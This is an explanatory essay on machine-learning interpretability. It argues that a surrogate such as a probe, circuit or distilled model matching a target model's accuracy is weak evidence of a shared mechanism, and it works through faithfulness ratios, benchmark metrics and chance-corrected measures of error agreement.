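# When matching task accuracy is not evidence of a matching mechanism

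## What it means for a surrogate to match a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, so no one can tell from the design what steps the trained network takes. Researchers therefore often study the network through something simpler. The network whose computation they want to explain is the *target model*, and anything they offer as a stand-in for all or part of it is a *surrogate*. The usual evidence for a surrogate is that it does about as well as the target model on some task. How strong that evidence is depends on the kind of match the explanation needs.

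For a given input, each component of a network produces a list of numbers called its *activation*. A component may be a whole layer or something smaller, such as an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. *Ablating* a component means replacing its activation with an uninformative value, such as its average over many inputs or its value on another input. If the network's output then changes, the component contributed to that output.

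A *probe* is one of four kinds of surrogate that recur in the literature. It is a small predictor, often linear, that a researcher trains to read a quantity from a network's activations, such as a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a film review. Researchers take a successful probe as a sign that the network represents the quantity, and sometimes as a sign that the network uses it.

Single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, which makes them poor units of explanation (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A *sparse dictionary* addresses this problem by describing the network's activity with features instead of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a few active features drawn from a large stock. A *transcoder* predicts a whole layer's output from its input, again through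 a few active features. Researchers hope that both kinds of features are closer to the units in which the network computes.

A *distilled student* is a separate model that learns to imitate the outputs of another model, its teacher. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), such a surrogate is attractive because a user can reason with it directly instead of querying the original. A *circuit*, by contrast, is a subset of the target model's own components and connections that its proponents claim carries out the task. Barez and colleagues report that researchers looking for the smallest set of components behind a capability count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a dataset that exercises the capability. This criterion measures performance, although the circuit is meant to describe a mechanism.

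### Mechanisms and levels of description

A *mechanism* here is the set of intermediate quantities a system computes, together with how each causes the next, at a stated level of detail. The level must be stated because two systems that share a mechanism under a coarse description can differ under a finer one. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for whatever organisation of activations, features and transformations produces a given behaviour, but comparing two systems requires the narrower definition.

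The vision scientist David Marr gave the standard account of the levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. They are what the system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical device that runs the algorithm. A description at one level leaves the level below largely undetermined. For example, many algorithms add numbers correctly, and each can run on many devices.

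In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn tests theories of the mind by whether they are weakly or strongly equivalent to the person they model. A weakly equivalent theory accounts only for the input–output behaviour observed in the laboratory, while a strongly equivalent theory also gives the algorithm by which the person produces that behaviour. The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* lists three conditions for strong equivalence: the same input–output mapping, the same algorithm, and the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations. Its example of weak equivalence is ELIZA, a 1960s conversation program that sorted incoming sentences into templates and built replies from them. Some users were hard to convince that no human was answering, but Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had never meant it as a model of how people understand language.

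Most surrogates could not achieve full strong equivalence, and do not need to. A sparse autoencoder differs in architecture from the layer it reconstructs, and a small student model differs from its teacher. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues for an intermediate grade of equivalence for present-day AI, coarser than a shared algorithm and finer than shared outputs, at which two systems correspond in their process descriptions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) asks a related question, whether two networks implement the same high-level algorithm, and tries to answer it by comparing their representations without first writing the algorithm down. Most claims about surrogates fall between full strong equivalence and matching outputs, which is acceptable as long as the claim names the intermediate quantities that are supposed to correspond.

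### Two programs for parity

A small example is two programs that each compute the parity of all sixteen four-bit strings. Parity is 1 if a string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

The running-bit program stores a single bit, which starts at 0. It reads the string from left to right and flips the bit whenever it reads a 1. On the string 1011, the bit changes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, changes to 0, and returns to 1, which is the answer. The table program instead stores a list of the sixteen strings with the right answer beside each, finds the row for the string it has received, and prints the answer.

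Both programs are right on every four-bit string, so they are weakly equivalent on those strings, and comparing their answers cannot distinguish them. Their mechanisms still differ. After two steps, the running-bit program holds the parity of the first two bits, which the table program never computes. Reversing the running bit at that point makes the final answer wrong on all sixteen strings, while reversing one table entry makes it wrong on only one. The running-bit program can also process a fifth bit, but the table has no row for a five-bit string.

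A lookup table can pass an intervention test for a running computation if the choice of corresponding states is loose enough. For example, if we overwrite the table program's stored copy of the first two bits with the first two bits of another string, the final answer changes exactly as it would if we had replaced the running bit with its value on that other string. An intervention test must therefore specify in advance which states in the two systems correspond, and at what level of detail.

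The example also shows that whether two programs have "the same mechanism" depends on how much detail the description includes. Suppose another program keeps a running bit but reads from right to left. It shares a mechanism with the left-to-right program if the description is "accumulates parity one bit at a time". It does not if the description includes the intermediate values, because after two steps on the string 1000 the left-to-right program holds a 1 and the other holds a 0. Both descriptions are correct. The coarse one is enough for predicting what will happen with longer strings, but editing the state after the second step requires the fine one.

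### Questions, candidates and discrepancy

A general way to state what a surrogate must match comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). (The title recalls a brain-imaging study in which uncorrected statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The paper treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate and asks for three things before anyone judges it:

- a set of questions about the target model, with a weight on each (written μ);
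- a class of allowed explanations, such as linear probes or subsets of components (written E);
- a measure of discrepancy between the target model's answer to a question and the surrogate's (written D).

The questions need not be about ordinary inputs. "What would the network output if this activation had that value?" is a question too. The error of a surrogate *e* is then its average discrepancy over the questions:

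L(e) = average of D(target model's answer to q, surrogate's answer to q), with q drawn according to μ.

Familiar scores are special cases. For probe accuracy, the questions are about activations the network produces normally, the class is linear maps, and the discrepancy is classification error. A common measure of circuit quality uses subsets of the network as the class, ablates everything outside the candidate subset, and measures how much the output distribution changes. Interchange interventions, which replace an internal state with the state at the same site when the network runs on another input, provide another set of questions.

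*Task accuracy*, the share of inputs on which a system gives the correct answer, is an odd fit for this scheme because it doesn't compare the surrogate's answer to a particular input with the target model's answer to it. In its entry for performance benchmarks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the discrepancy as the difference between the target model's average performance and the average performance attributed to the surrogate. Each average compares a system's answers with the labels in a dataset.

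Faulty versions of the two parity programs can have the same accuracy but often give different answers. Suppose the running-bit program misreads the fourth bit as 0 whenever the string begins with 1. It then errs on the four strings that begin and end with 1, and scores 12 out of 16, or 75%. Suppose the table has misprints in four rows, all for strings that begin with 0, so it also scores 75%. The programs match perfectly by the benchmark's measure, but they give different answers on eight of the sixteen strings, as many as would be expected on average if both answered at random.

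Comparing answers directly removes this defect, but several explanations may still fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model receives one bit, X. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the model outputs 1 if either node holds a 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node is enough to produce it. When every node outside the circuit is ablated to 0, the circuit with A alone reproduces the output perfectly, as do the circuit with B alone and the circuit with both. Preferring smaller circuits does not help, because it rules out the circuit with both nodes, which is the only complete account, and gives no basis for choosing between the other two.

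Questions about interventions do help distinguish the circuits. If we force A to 1, the real model outputs 1 whatever X is. The circuit with B alone predicts that the output will still follow X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. The paper shows more generally that if some candidate matches the model exactly on every question, adding questions can shrink the set of candidates that do so but never enlarge it. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the redundant routes.

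A researcher who is free to choose the questions can choose ones that favour a particular explanation. The paper concedes this. It holds that no choice of questions is correct apart from a purpose, and requires only that researchers declare their purpose. That is enough to expose what the paper calls a mismatch between estimand and claim, in which the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. A claim about mechanism that rests on task accuracy is one such mismatch.

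### From matching scores to matching effects

A surrogate can match a target model in several ways, listed here in rough order of strictness. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the two correct parity programs.

| Match | What the test compares | Running bit against table |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Each system's share of correct answers | Equal, at 100% |
| Answers (*agreement*) | The two systems' answers, input by input, right or wrong | The same on all 16 strings |
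| Output distributions | The probability each system gives to every possible answer | The same, as both give one answer with certainty |
| Responses to changed inputs (*counterfactual agreement*) | How each system's answer changes when someone edits the input | The same while the string keeps four bits; a fifth bit separates them |
| Responses to internal interventions (*intervention consistency*) | Whether matching changes to internal states have the same effect | Different: only one program has a running bit to reverse |

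Agreement also has two narrower forms. *Correct agreement* counts only the inputs the target model gets right. *Error agreement* counts only those it gets wrong and requires the surrogate to give the same wrong answer.

A match in one row does not guarantee a match in the next. The faulty parity programs had equal accuracy but gave the same answer only half the time. Two models can also give the same answer with very different output distributions, as when both answer "yes" to a question, one with a probability of 51% and the other with 99%.

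The step from matching outputs to matching responses to changed inputs is less obvious, because an edited input is just another input. A surrogate that gave the target model's output on every possible input would also respond correctly to every edit. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes this exact equivalence over a whole domain from empirical fidelity. For large networks, researchers ordinarily have only empirical fidelity, measured on a sample that may hide many differences between the surrogate and the model. Pylyshyn imagines a box that emits single and double electrical spikes. The double spike almost always comes before the single one, except after one particular signal. A simulation of this pattern would be easy to write and would fit every observation, but we would learn almost nothing about the box from it. The box is transmitting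 English words in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c", which disappears when the box transmits German.

Measurements on language models support the same conclusion. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can stand in for a closed one, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. They gave eleven models from four families yes-or-no reading questions from the BoolQ benchmark and measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far that preference moved. Across all pairs of models, one model's preferences explained a median of 72% of the variation in the other's, but the median was 45% for the changes caused by deleting sentences.

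Even the higher figure overstates the match, because part of it reflects only that both models tend to know the right answer. Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o shared 66% of their variation over all questions, but 42% and 35% when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by true answer. On questions that both models answered correctly, the models agreed better about the deletions than about the preferences, reversing the usual order. So although the table ranks the tests by how demanding they are, a surrogate's scores need not fall steadily from one row to the next.

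Two models can have similar internals, by a measure that is easy to take, even when the similarity has almost no bearing on what drives their answers. Chlenski and colleagues found that the open models had nearly interchangeable average attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives to each part of the prompt. The median shared variation was 90%. Yet one model's attention patterns accounted for only about half a per cent of the variation in how another responded to deleted sentences.

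## Reading an accuracy score that holds or rises

The accuracy scores of the target model and the surrogate limit how often the two can disagree. These limits are usually loose, especially on the inputs the target model gets wrong.

### What two scores imply by arithmetic

Suppose the target model is right on a share *p* of the inputs and the surrogate on a share *q* of the same inputs. Where one is right and the other wrong, their answers differ, and this happens on at least |p − q| of the inputs. Where both are right, their answers coincide, provided each input has a single correct answer. They can therefore differ only where at least one of them errs, which gives

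|p − q| ≤ share of inputs with different answers ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − q), capped at 1.

Two systems with the same accuracy disagree most when they never err on the same input. If both score 90%, they may agree on every input or disagree on up to 20% of them. If both score 60%, they may disagree on up to 80%.

Now let the model score 90% and the surrogate 94%. They differ on between 4% and 16% of the inputs. Both are right on at least 84%, so correct agreement is at least 84/90, or 93%. Error agreement has no such floor, but it does have a ceiling. The surrogate errs on only 6% of the inputs, and it cannot repeat the model's mistake on an input that it gets right. Even if every one of its errors copies one of the model's, it reproduces only six in ten of them. In general, when q exceeds p,

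error agreement ≤ (1 − q) / (1 − p),

which here is 0.06/0.10, or 60%. So a surrogate that outscores the model necessarily fails to reproduce some of its mistakes, and the larger the gain, the more it misses.

The ceiling can be low in practice. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that switching off a few attention heads in the language model SmolLM3 raised its accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5%. The altered model can therefore repeat at most 56% (16.5/29.6) of the intact model's errors. This ceiling is 100% minus the relative reduction in error, which the paper gives as 44%, so readers can calculate it for any result reported as a relative error reduction.

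### How a circuit can exceed the model it explains

Researchers usually score circuits by how strongly they favour the right answer, not by how often they give it. The measure, *m*, is the raw score for the right answer minus the raw score for a particular wrong one, averaged over inputs. It is convenient to call this the circuit's lead. The *faithfulness ratio* compares the circuit's lead with the full model's, taking both from the lead that remains when everything is ablated:

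f = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated)).

A ratio of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's lead, and a ratio of 1 means the circuit's lead equals the model's. Papers often describe the ratio as the proportion of the model's performance that the circuit explains, although it can exceed 1, which a proportion cannot.

A hypothetical model has four components that add +4, +2, +1 and −3 to the lead, which is 0 when all four are ablated. The full model's lead is therefore 4. A circuit that keeps the three positive components has a lead of 7 and a ratio of 1.75. Its lead is larger than the model's because it leaves out the component that pushes towards the wrong answer. A circuit with only the +4 component has a ratio of exactly 1, because the effects of the three missing components happen to cancel. (Components in a real network interact, so their effects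 don't simply add up.) A circuit with a ratio of 1 can therefore be missing as much of the model as one with a ratio above 1.

Hanna and Mueller (2024) report a far larger excess in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied garden-path sentences, which suggest one grammatical structure but turn out to have another. A comma following "After the politician signed the bill" fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" starts a new clause. For sentences of this type, their circuit in the small model Pythia-70m had 65 sparse-autoencoder features and a faithfulness ratio of 3.48. Their circuit for another type, such as "The guitarist knew the song", had 155 features and a ratio of 0.20.

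Hanna and Mueller treat the ratio of 3.48 as a defect. They suspect that the circuit lacks many important features with a negative effect, which favour the garden-path reading. Lowering the threshold for including features moved the ratio slowly and unevenly towards 1, but getting close took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand, so they do not claim to have described the full mechanism. The circuit still contains real causes, since turning its labelled features up or down reversed the model's preferred reading.

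The averaging method may also have inflated the figure. The formula averages the ratios from each sentence, so a sentence on which the full model's lead is close to the ablated lead has a tiny denominator and can dominate the result. Suppose the ablated lead is 0. On one sentence the circuit and the model both have a lead of 4, and on another the circuit has a lead of 3 and the model 0.5. The two ratios are 1 and 6, with a mean of 3.5. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives about 1.6.

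Other researchers have counted it in a circuit's favour when it scores higher than the full model. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, report results under the heading "Identified circuits outperform or match the full model". One of their tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They kept 40 of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small and gave the rest activations from corrupted prompts. This circuit had a lead of 3.62, against 3.55 for the full model. An earlier, hand-built circuit of 26 heads reached 4.11. With all heads corrupted the lead was −3.55, so the two circuits' ratios are about 1.01 and 1.08.

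O'Neill and Bui write that their circuit significantly surpasses the full model on a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt. Their table supports this for one measure, the sharpness of the cut-off between valid and invalid years (5.76% against 5.57%). The circuit scores slightly lower on the other measure, the difference in probability between valid and invalid years (76.54% against 76.96%).

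These numbers support the claim that the chosen heads are sufficient for most of what the task needs, since a random set of 40 heads from outside the IOI circuit had a lead of −2.23. They do not support O'Neill and Bui's statement that a ratio of 1 indicates complete agreement with the unablated model, because a circuit can match the model's average lead and still give different answers. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses the same ratio but takes the opposite view of its purpose, holding that an ideal circuit replicates the full model's behaviour and need not be the one that scores best. On this view, a ratio above 1 counts against a circuit. Tests in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) give this some support, since two IOI circuits with ratios of 1.17 and 1.49 reproduced only 11–12% of the model's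 errors.

### Two goals, two metrics

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trace this confusion to two goals that share the name "faithfulness". Some researchers want the components that help a model perform a task, while others want every component with a measurable effect, including those that hurt. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which the paper introduces, gives each goal its own metric. Both start from the faithfulness ratios of a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them:

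- The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of the ratio against circuit size. Higher is better, with no upper limit.
- The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1. The best value is 0, and a circuit loses as much for being 0.5 above the model as for being 0.5 below it.

The four-component model shows how the metrics can disagree. One method adds components in order of their effect on the lead, most positive first, while another orders them by the absolute size of that effect. The table gives the ratio at each circuit size, using plain averages instead of areas.

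| Components kept | Most positive first | Largest effect first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (+4) | 1.00 (+4) |
| 2 | 1.50 (+4, +2) | 0.25 (+4, −3) |
| 3 | 1.75 (+4, +2, +1) | 0.75 (+4, −3, +2) |
| 4 | 1.00 (all) | 1.00 (all) |
| Average ratio (as in CPR) | **1.31** | 0.75 |
| Average distance from 1 (as in CMD) | 0.31 | **0.25** |

With three components, the circuit of helpful parts scores higher on performance (1.75 versus 0.75) but worse on distance (0.75 versus 0.25, where lower is better). The two methods rank the same way on both measures when the scores are averaged over all sizes.

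In the benchmark's own results, for example, EAP-IG-inputs, a method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B. No single series of circuits could have both scores, because a curve that averages 3.20 lies on average at least 2.20 away from 1. Mueller and colleagues explain in an appendix that they built the circuits differently for the two metrics, choosing the connections with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest scores of either sign for CMD. The same estimates therefore produce circuits far stronger than the model or very close to it, depending on whether the selection includes connections that work against the right answer.

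Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, and it is the more relevant of the two for judging a surrogate. But it still compares leads, which can match on average even when the answers differ. If the model's lead is +3 on one input and −1 on another, and the circuit's is +1 on both, the averages are equal, but only the circuit gets the second input right.

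People still combine the two metrics, even though they were separated. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a competition built on the benchmark, one team's entry was especially strong on CMD and another's had the best CPR. The team with the best CPR tuned part of its method by minimising CMD minus CPR, as described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For a single circuit with a ratio *f* of 1 or more, that difference is (f − 1) − f, or −1. If both metrics are computed on the same circuits, the objective penalises a ratio below 1 but has the same value whether a circuit matches the model or doubles its lead.

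### Why a surrogate might score higher

The size of a gain gives little indication of where it came from, and the possible causes differ in what they imply about mechanism.

When the surrogate is a circuit, the most likely cause of a score that holds or rises is *dropped opposing components*. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* also reports small held-out gains for SmolLM3, of 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points, on reading questions, commonsense completion and programming. Similarly, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a few heads gave a 15-billion-parameter model up to 271 more correct predictions on one task, but performance collapsed when the researchers removed too many. The researchers believe the removals resolve competition between circuits, but the accuracy figures do not establish this.

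The check is to restore the omitted components that lower the score most and see whether the ratio falls towards 1 and the model's own mistakes return. It also helps to select components by the absolute size of their effect from the outset. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does this because a circuit can perform close to the model and still miss components that inhibit performance. A circuit that gains accuracy by omitting such components can still largely share the model's mechanism. All of its components come from the model, and it may well describe how the model reaches right answers. But it leaves out the components that work against those answers, so it is a poor guide to the model's failures.

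A surrogate with its own trained weights may owe its gain to *added capacity*, meaning that it does part of the computation itself. Probes can beat the model's own answers this way, and student models can beat their teachers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether a representation contains information from whether a linear map can read it off. It describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. Such a probe may be better at finding structure that is already there, or it may compute something that no later part of the network computes. To check, one can train the same kind of predictor on the raw input, or on the activations of a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, the gain comes from the predictor. The network may still hold the information the surrogate uses, but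 it doesn't perform the steps that produced the gain, so the gain is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

With a *shifted decision threshold*, by contrast, the surrogate can share all of the model's computation except the last step. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". The model answers "yes" to all 50 of those and to 10 of the others, so its accuracy is 90%. The surrogate computes the same score for each question but uses a slightly higher threshold for answering "yes", which corrects four of the ten mistakes and introduces no new ones. Its accuracy is 94%, all six of its errors are also the model's, and error agreement is at its ceiling of 60%.

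Adding a constant, fitted on separate data, to the target model's scores tests whether the threshold explains the surrogate's gain. If the model then matches the surrogate, the threshold is enough to explain it. A measure that ignores the threshold, such as the chance that a random "yes" case outscores a random "no" case, should also be about equal for the two systems. The same control can expose false signs of a better match. Zhang and colleagues tried to make a circuit reproduce more of the model's errors by changing the replacement activations, but found that shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name did at least as well.

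The remaining cause, *cues in the labels*, affects surrogates trained on correct answers instead of the model's answers. If true statements in a dataset tend to be longer than false ones, a probe can score well by detecting length, whether or not the network uses length to answer. A fresh sample from the same dataset will not reveal this because it contains the same cue, so the test data must remove or reverse the cue. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), on detecting deception in language models, notes that a probe with near-perfect results on data like its training data can fall below chance on other data. A reversed cue would explain a score below chance, but so could other differences between datasets. A gain that disappears under this check reflects the dataset and is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

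### Close to the network, worse on the data

A lower accuracy score also does not show that a surrogate fails to resemble the model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained linear models to imitate neural networks that predict numbers. The match was measured with R², the share of variation that a set of predictions accounts for, where 1 is perfect. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. An ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78.

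The surrogate thus tracked the network closely but predicted the data worse than a simple baseline of the same form. It missed only a small share of the variation in the network's behaviour, but that share mattered a great deal for accuracy. The baseline is the better choice for predicting costs, while the surrogate is the better linear summary of the network, whatever its accuracy.

The size of the gap calls for some caution. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the data used for scoring, the four figures would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is implausible for medical costs. Imperfect fitting or a small test sample probably explains part of the gap. Eshbaugh refers to several cases where surrogates do worse than baselines, but the only clear one is in the insurance data. In his synthetic example, the surrogate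 and the baseline do equally badly, and the surrogate does not track the network either.

His experiment on Californian house prices shows another way accuracy and fidelity can diverge. He trained the network on districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it there and on the richest tenth. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in both groups, with an R² near 0.65. In the middle group, the network's typical error was 0.519 and the surrogate's was 0.199 higher. Among the richest districts, the network's error rose to 0.927 and the surrogate's was 0.086 lower. The surrogate was more accurate than the network there because the network had become worse at the task, while the surrogate's fidelity had barely changed.

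## Comparing the two systems' errors

Accuracy scores don't show whether two systems err on the same inputs or, when they do, whether they give the same wrong answer. Checking this requires only each system's answer to each input, so the comparison works even if the surrogate's internals are nothing like the target model's.

### Scoring against the model's answers

Zhang and colleagues recommend a procedure for circuits that suits any surrogate that produces answers. The researcher first runs the target model on the test inputs and separates those it gets right from those it gets wrong. This split stays the same for every surrogate, whatever its size or ablation method. The researcher then scores the surrogate on each group against the model's answers instead of the correct ones. The score on the first group is correct agreement, and the score on the second is error agreement, which counts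 only identical wrong answers. Both systems must choose from the same list of candidate answers, with a rule for ties fixed in advance.

Reports should give agreement on the model's right answers and agreement on its wrong answers, because an overall figure can hide poor agreement on the smaller group. If the model is 95% accurate and the surrogate matches 99% of its right answers but 10% of its wrong ones, overall agreement is still about 95%. Reporting only the difference between the two figures is not enough either, since it also shrinks when a surrogate gets worse at matching right answers.

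A surrogate can fail to reproduce one of the model's errors by giving the correct answer or a different wrong one. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating these cases by also reporting how often the surrogate gives any wrong answer on the inputs the model gets wrong. If the surrogate is wrong on 70% of those inputs and error agreement is 50%, it gives the correct answer on 30% of them and a different wrong answer on 20%.

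Errors are especially informative when both systems are nearly always right. Suppose a target model and an unrelated system are each 97% accurate on four-option questions, with their errors scattered at random. When the model is right, the unrelated system gives the same answer 97% of the time, almost as often as an exact copy would. When the model is wrong, the unrelated system gives the same wrong answer only 1% of the time, because it errs on 3% of questions and picks the same wrong option in a third of those cases. One matching error therefore favours a copy over an unrelated system by 100 to 1, as much as about 150 matching correct answers. Real errors are not scattered at random, which weakens this evidence considerably.

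### Correcting for chance

Two systems will share some errors by chance, and inaccurate systems will share more of them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called *error consistency* to correct for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, to the pattern of right and wrong answers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

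"Agreement" here means only that both systems are right or both are wrong. For systems with accuracies *p* and *q*, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose both systems are 90% accurate on 1,000 items and share 40 errors:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 840 | 60 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 |

Observed agreement is 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Kappa is therefore 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. It would be 0 if the systems shared 10 errors, the number expected by chance, and 1 if they shared all 100.

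In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two equally accurate systems as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap, if it answered the rest independently. In the example, copying a third of the responses accounts for about 33 of the shared errors, and the other 7 arise by chance.

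When the accuracies differ, kappa cannot reach 1. For a surrogate with 94% accuracy and a model with 90%, the maximum is 0.73, which occurs when the model makes all of the surrogate's errors. If exactly one system is perfect, kappa is 0 regardless of the other's errors, and if both are perfect, it is undefined.

### When there are several ways to be wrong

Kappa doesn't take into account which wrong answer each system gave. In the example, kappa is 0.33 whether the systems gave the same wrong answer on all 40 shared errors or on none of them. Error agreement would be 40% in the first case and 0% in the second.

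Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes the answers into account, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as kappa, but observed agreement is now the probability that the two systems would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own output probabilities. For chance agreement, the measure assumes that an independent system spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. With *k* options per question, this gives

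chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (k − 1),

where *p* and *q* are now the average probabilities that the systems give to the correct option.

If probabilities are unavailable, one can assign a probability of 1 to the answer each system chose. If the questions in the example have four options, chance agreement is then 81.3%. CAPA is 0.36 if the systems gave the same wrong answer on all 40 shared errors and 0.20 if they gave the same wrong answer on only 10. Even with no matching wrong answers, it would be 0.14, because both systems are right on 840 items, 30 more than chance predicts. CAPA therefore still counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it complements error agreement but doesn't replace it.

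Using the full probabilities helps when a model's options are nearly tied. Goel and colleagues describe two models choosing between two options, where one assigns them probabilities of 49% and 51% and the other 51% and 49%. The models choose opposite answers even though their probabilities are nearly identical. But using probabilities also makes the scores harder to interpret. In another of the paper's examples, two models answer two questions with two options each. One model gives the first option a probability of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, while the other gives it 70% and 60%. The first option is correct only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong. Kappa is therefore 1, but CAPA is 0.21. An exact copy of the more confident model would score only 0.49 against it, because two draws from the same uncertain distribution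 often differ. A surrogate's CAPA therefore needs to be compared with the target model's score against itself.

### Networks and people on the same images

Geirhos and colleagues developed error consistency to test whether image-recognition networks process images the way people do. They used existing data from ten people who had viewed each image for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. They had 16 standard networks classify the same images, along with CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the primate visual system. CORnet-S had the top score on a benchmark of similarity to the brain, and its developers called it the best current model of the pathway that recognises objects. The most extensive test used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

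| Pair | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 (a standard network) and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S's errors were no closer to people's than ResNet-50's were, and those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, were slightly closer, at 0.080. The networks' errors were far more similar to one another than to people's, even when the networks' designs differed. The highest value for any pair was 0.793, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer one.

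The gap between people and networks looks larger than it is because their accuracies were so different. An answer counted as correct if it named the shape, which people did about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 did 18% of the time. With those accuracies, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the maximum. The comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 does not have this problem, since both had an accuracy of 18% and therefore the same limit on kappa. On ordinary photographs, where people and networks were about equally accurate, Geirhos and colleagues still found a large difference, but they had only two human observers and few errors to compare.

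The same problem affects a result that seems to link kappa to mechanism. Across four networks, kappa with people rose from 0.066 to 0.195 as the share of shape-based decisions rose from about 20% to 81%. Relying on shape makes a network process these images more as people do, but it also makes the network more accurate on them, which raises the maximum kappa.

### How much data the comparison needs

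Researchers often publish kappa without an interval, although a few items can change it considerably. Klein and colleagues compute an interval by bootstrapping. They randomly draw as many items as the original test had, with replacement, keeping both systems' results on each item together. They recompute kappa, repeat the process many times, and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. To test whether a kappa differs from chance, they simulate pairs of independent systems with accuracies like those observed and count how often a pair's kappa is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

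Klein and colleagues then re-examined two benchmarks that rank networks by their error consistency with people. On Model-VS-Human, which covers 52 networks, they confirmed that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people, but many of the differences between individual networks did not hold up. Every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking, although the ranking as a whole changed little from one resampling to the next. On Brain-Score, the benchmark that CORnet-S once led, they could not determine from the data which of the top ten networks came second. They had to estimate the Brain-Score intervals by simulation because nobody had kept the networks' answers to individual items.

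Two surrogates tested on the same items can differ reliably even if the intervals around their scores overlap, so it is better to bootstrap the difference between the scores.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per system and accuracies of about 75%, and no higher than 90%. With 400 items, an interval around a true kappa of 0.5 spans about 0.2. In the worked example with 1,000 items, the interval around the kappa of 0.33 is roughly 0.24 to 0.43, using a standard approximation. Error agreement is even less certain because it is based only on the model's 100 errors, so a figure of 40% could easily be 30% or 50%. If the model were 98% accurate, there would be only 20 errors in the same 1,000 items.

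### Errors that coincide for other reasons

On some questions, almost any system makes the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. In a second comparison, of 349 models on a leaderboard with mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. When more accurate models were both wrong, they agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was attractive.

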